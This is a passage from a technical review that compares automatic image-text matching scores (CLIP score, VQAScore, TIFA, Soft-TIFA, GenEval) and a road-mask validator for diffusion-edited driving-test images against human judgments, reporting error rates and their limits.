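Unlike CLIP, a question-answering model processes the image and the text together, so the words can affect which visual details it uses. The table compares the two scores on Winoground, the test with reordered captions, and on three collections where people judged whether generated images matched their descriptions. For those three, it gives the AUROC, the chance that a matching image scores higher than a non-matching one.

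| Test | Guessing | CLIP score | VQAScore | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, image test | 25.0% | 11.5% | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Winoground, group test | 16.7% | 7.8% | 46.0% | 85.5% |
| DrawBench | 50% | 49.1% | 85.3% | – |
| EditBench | 50% | 60.6% | 77.0% | – |
| COCO-T2I | 50% | 63.7% | 85.0% | – |

Lin and colleagues also ran *TIFA*'s method with the same answering model, and it passed only 16.0% of Winoground's group tests. They blame the automatically written questions. For a text about one person talking angrily on the phone while another sits happily, a similar method produced the question "is the someone talking on the phone?", which doesn't identify either person.

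LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of such questions when the correct answer was "No", and each of these errors could cause a false acceptance. A tester can set a stricter threshold by using the probability of "Yes" instead of the answer itself.

Not all comparisons favour the newer methods. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) tested whether scores correctly order and separate images according to their errors. *TIFA* and several similar methods did not significantly outperform the CLIP score, particularly on a difficult set of errors that occurred naturally in generated images.

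### Newer models and newer generators

The answering models have improved since then. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used the 2025 model Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures with up to ten elements to check, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". With this model, *TIFA* had an AUROC of 91.6% and VQAScore had 92.4%.

Their own method, Soft-TIFA, reached 94.5%. It uses one fixed question per element and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the expected answers. If four probabilities are 0.95 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.77 but the geometric mean is 0.53, so one missing element lowers the geometric mean much more than the average.

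An AUROC of 94.5% is still too low to certify images. If the scores could be rescaled so that correct and wrong pictures each followed a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that accepted only 1% of the wrong pictures would reject about 53% of the correct ones. The average score also shouldn't be used to estimate the share of correct pictures. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the average score was 44.6%, but people found only 31.0% of the pictures entirely correct. Checking a single class label should be easier than checking ten elements, but these results don't show how much easier.

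Error rates also change as generators improve. The original GenEval, from 2023, finds objects with a detector trained on everyday photographs and identifies their colours with CLIP. At its release, it matched people's verdicts on 83% of images. By 2025, it accepted only 75.4% of the pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people accepted 93.1%. In one example, the detector missed a dining table that people easily recognised. VQAScore's agreement with people also fell on pictures from generators newer than the answering model, though Soft-TIFA's fell less. This is another reason to remeasure error rates after switching to a new generator.

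Work from 2026 fits this pattern. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that the original GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct, but no people labelled them. In *DynEval* (2026), the *GenEval 2* method agreed with human ratings better than VQAScore did in every comparison, but its agreement scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.71. Ratings that include image quality may explain some of that gap. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) cross-checks answers by putting the same questions to a second, independent model.

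VQAScore can also help a tester choose among several versions of an edit. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that using VQAScore to pick the best of three to nine candidates raised human ratings more than using other scores did. However, all the candidates may be wrong, including the one with the highest score.

Nobody appears to have measured how often these methods accept test inputs that lost their label. Researchers could test this directly by asking a current model which digit, if any, each of the 1,000 images from the human study shows, and comparing its answers with the assessors'. GPT-5.1's results don't answer this because its instructions concerned only validity.

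### Comparing the road before and after an edit

If the correct answer depends on one part of the picture, a tester can check that part alone. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that keep a car in its lane. A diffusion model turns each driving-simulator picture into a different scene, such as a forest or a dust storm. The car still drives on the simulator's road, so the new picture must show a road of the same shape.

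Their validator uses a network that marks every pixel as road or background. It runs this network on the original and edited pictures, compares the two road masks using the targeted score from Lambertenghi and Stocco's study, and accepts the edit if the similarity is at least 0.9. The researchers set this threshold by comparing 150 pictures of straight roads, left turns and right turns and inspecting a sample of the decisions.

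People then judged 108 pairs of pictures, half of which the validator had accepted. They reached a two-thirds majority on 87.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report that the validator wrongly accepted only 3% of the images, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. Those three errors are 6% of the 51 accepted pairs and 13% of the 23 pairs with a different road (95% confidence interval about 3% to 34%). The validator also rejected 16 of the 64 good pairs, or 25%.

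The 13% false acceptance rate is probably lower than it would be in normal use, because the researchers deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected pairs. In their driving tests, the validator rejected about 48% of the pictures from one editing method, 12% from another and under 1% from a third, or about 20% on average. If the validator rejected 20% of pictures and the error rates among accepted and rejected pictures stayed the same, the false acceptance rate would be about 29%, and 6% of the accepted pictures would still be bad.

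That share may be higher for the method with the most rejections, which edits the whole picture from a written instruction. This method also caused the most failures. In the least familiar scenes, the driving network DAVE-2 left its lane 66 times with it, compared with 7 and 4 times with the other two methods. Nobody checked the road separately in the pictures that preceded these failures.

Inpainting, the method with under 1% rejections, copies the road's pixels from the simulator and repaints only the surroundings. This keeps the road unchanged, so the validator has little to reject.

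A road mask shows only the road's outline, so it can't show whether a solid lane marking has become dashed or whether the surface looks icy. Baresi and colleagues had to decide for themselves to exclude snow and rain, because lower friction could call for different steering. They kept "winter" as a test condition, and the mask can't show whether the diffusion model added snow to those images.

For city driving, they also compared the masks of pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, each with the threshold of 0.9. The edited scenes exposed 25 cases of driving through a red light, compared with none in the original scenes. But a mask records a traffic light's position, not its colour. In these tests, a faster network trained to imitate the diffusion model redrew the whole picture. If it made a red light look green, the masks would still match, and the tester would count the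 car driving on as a failure.
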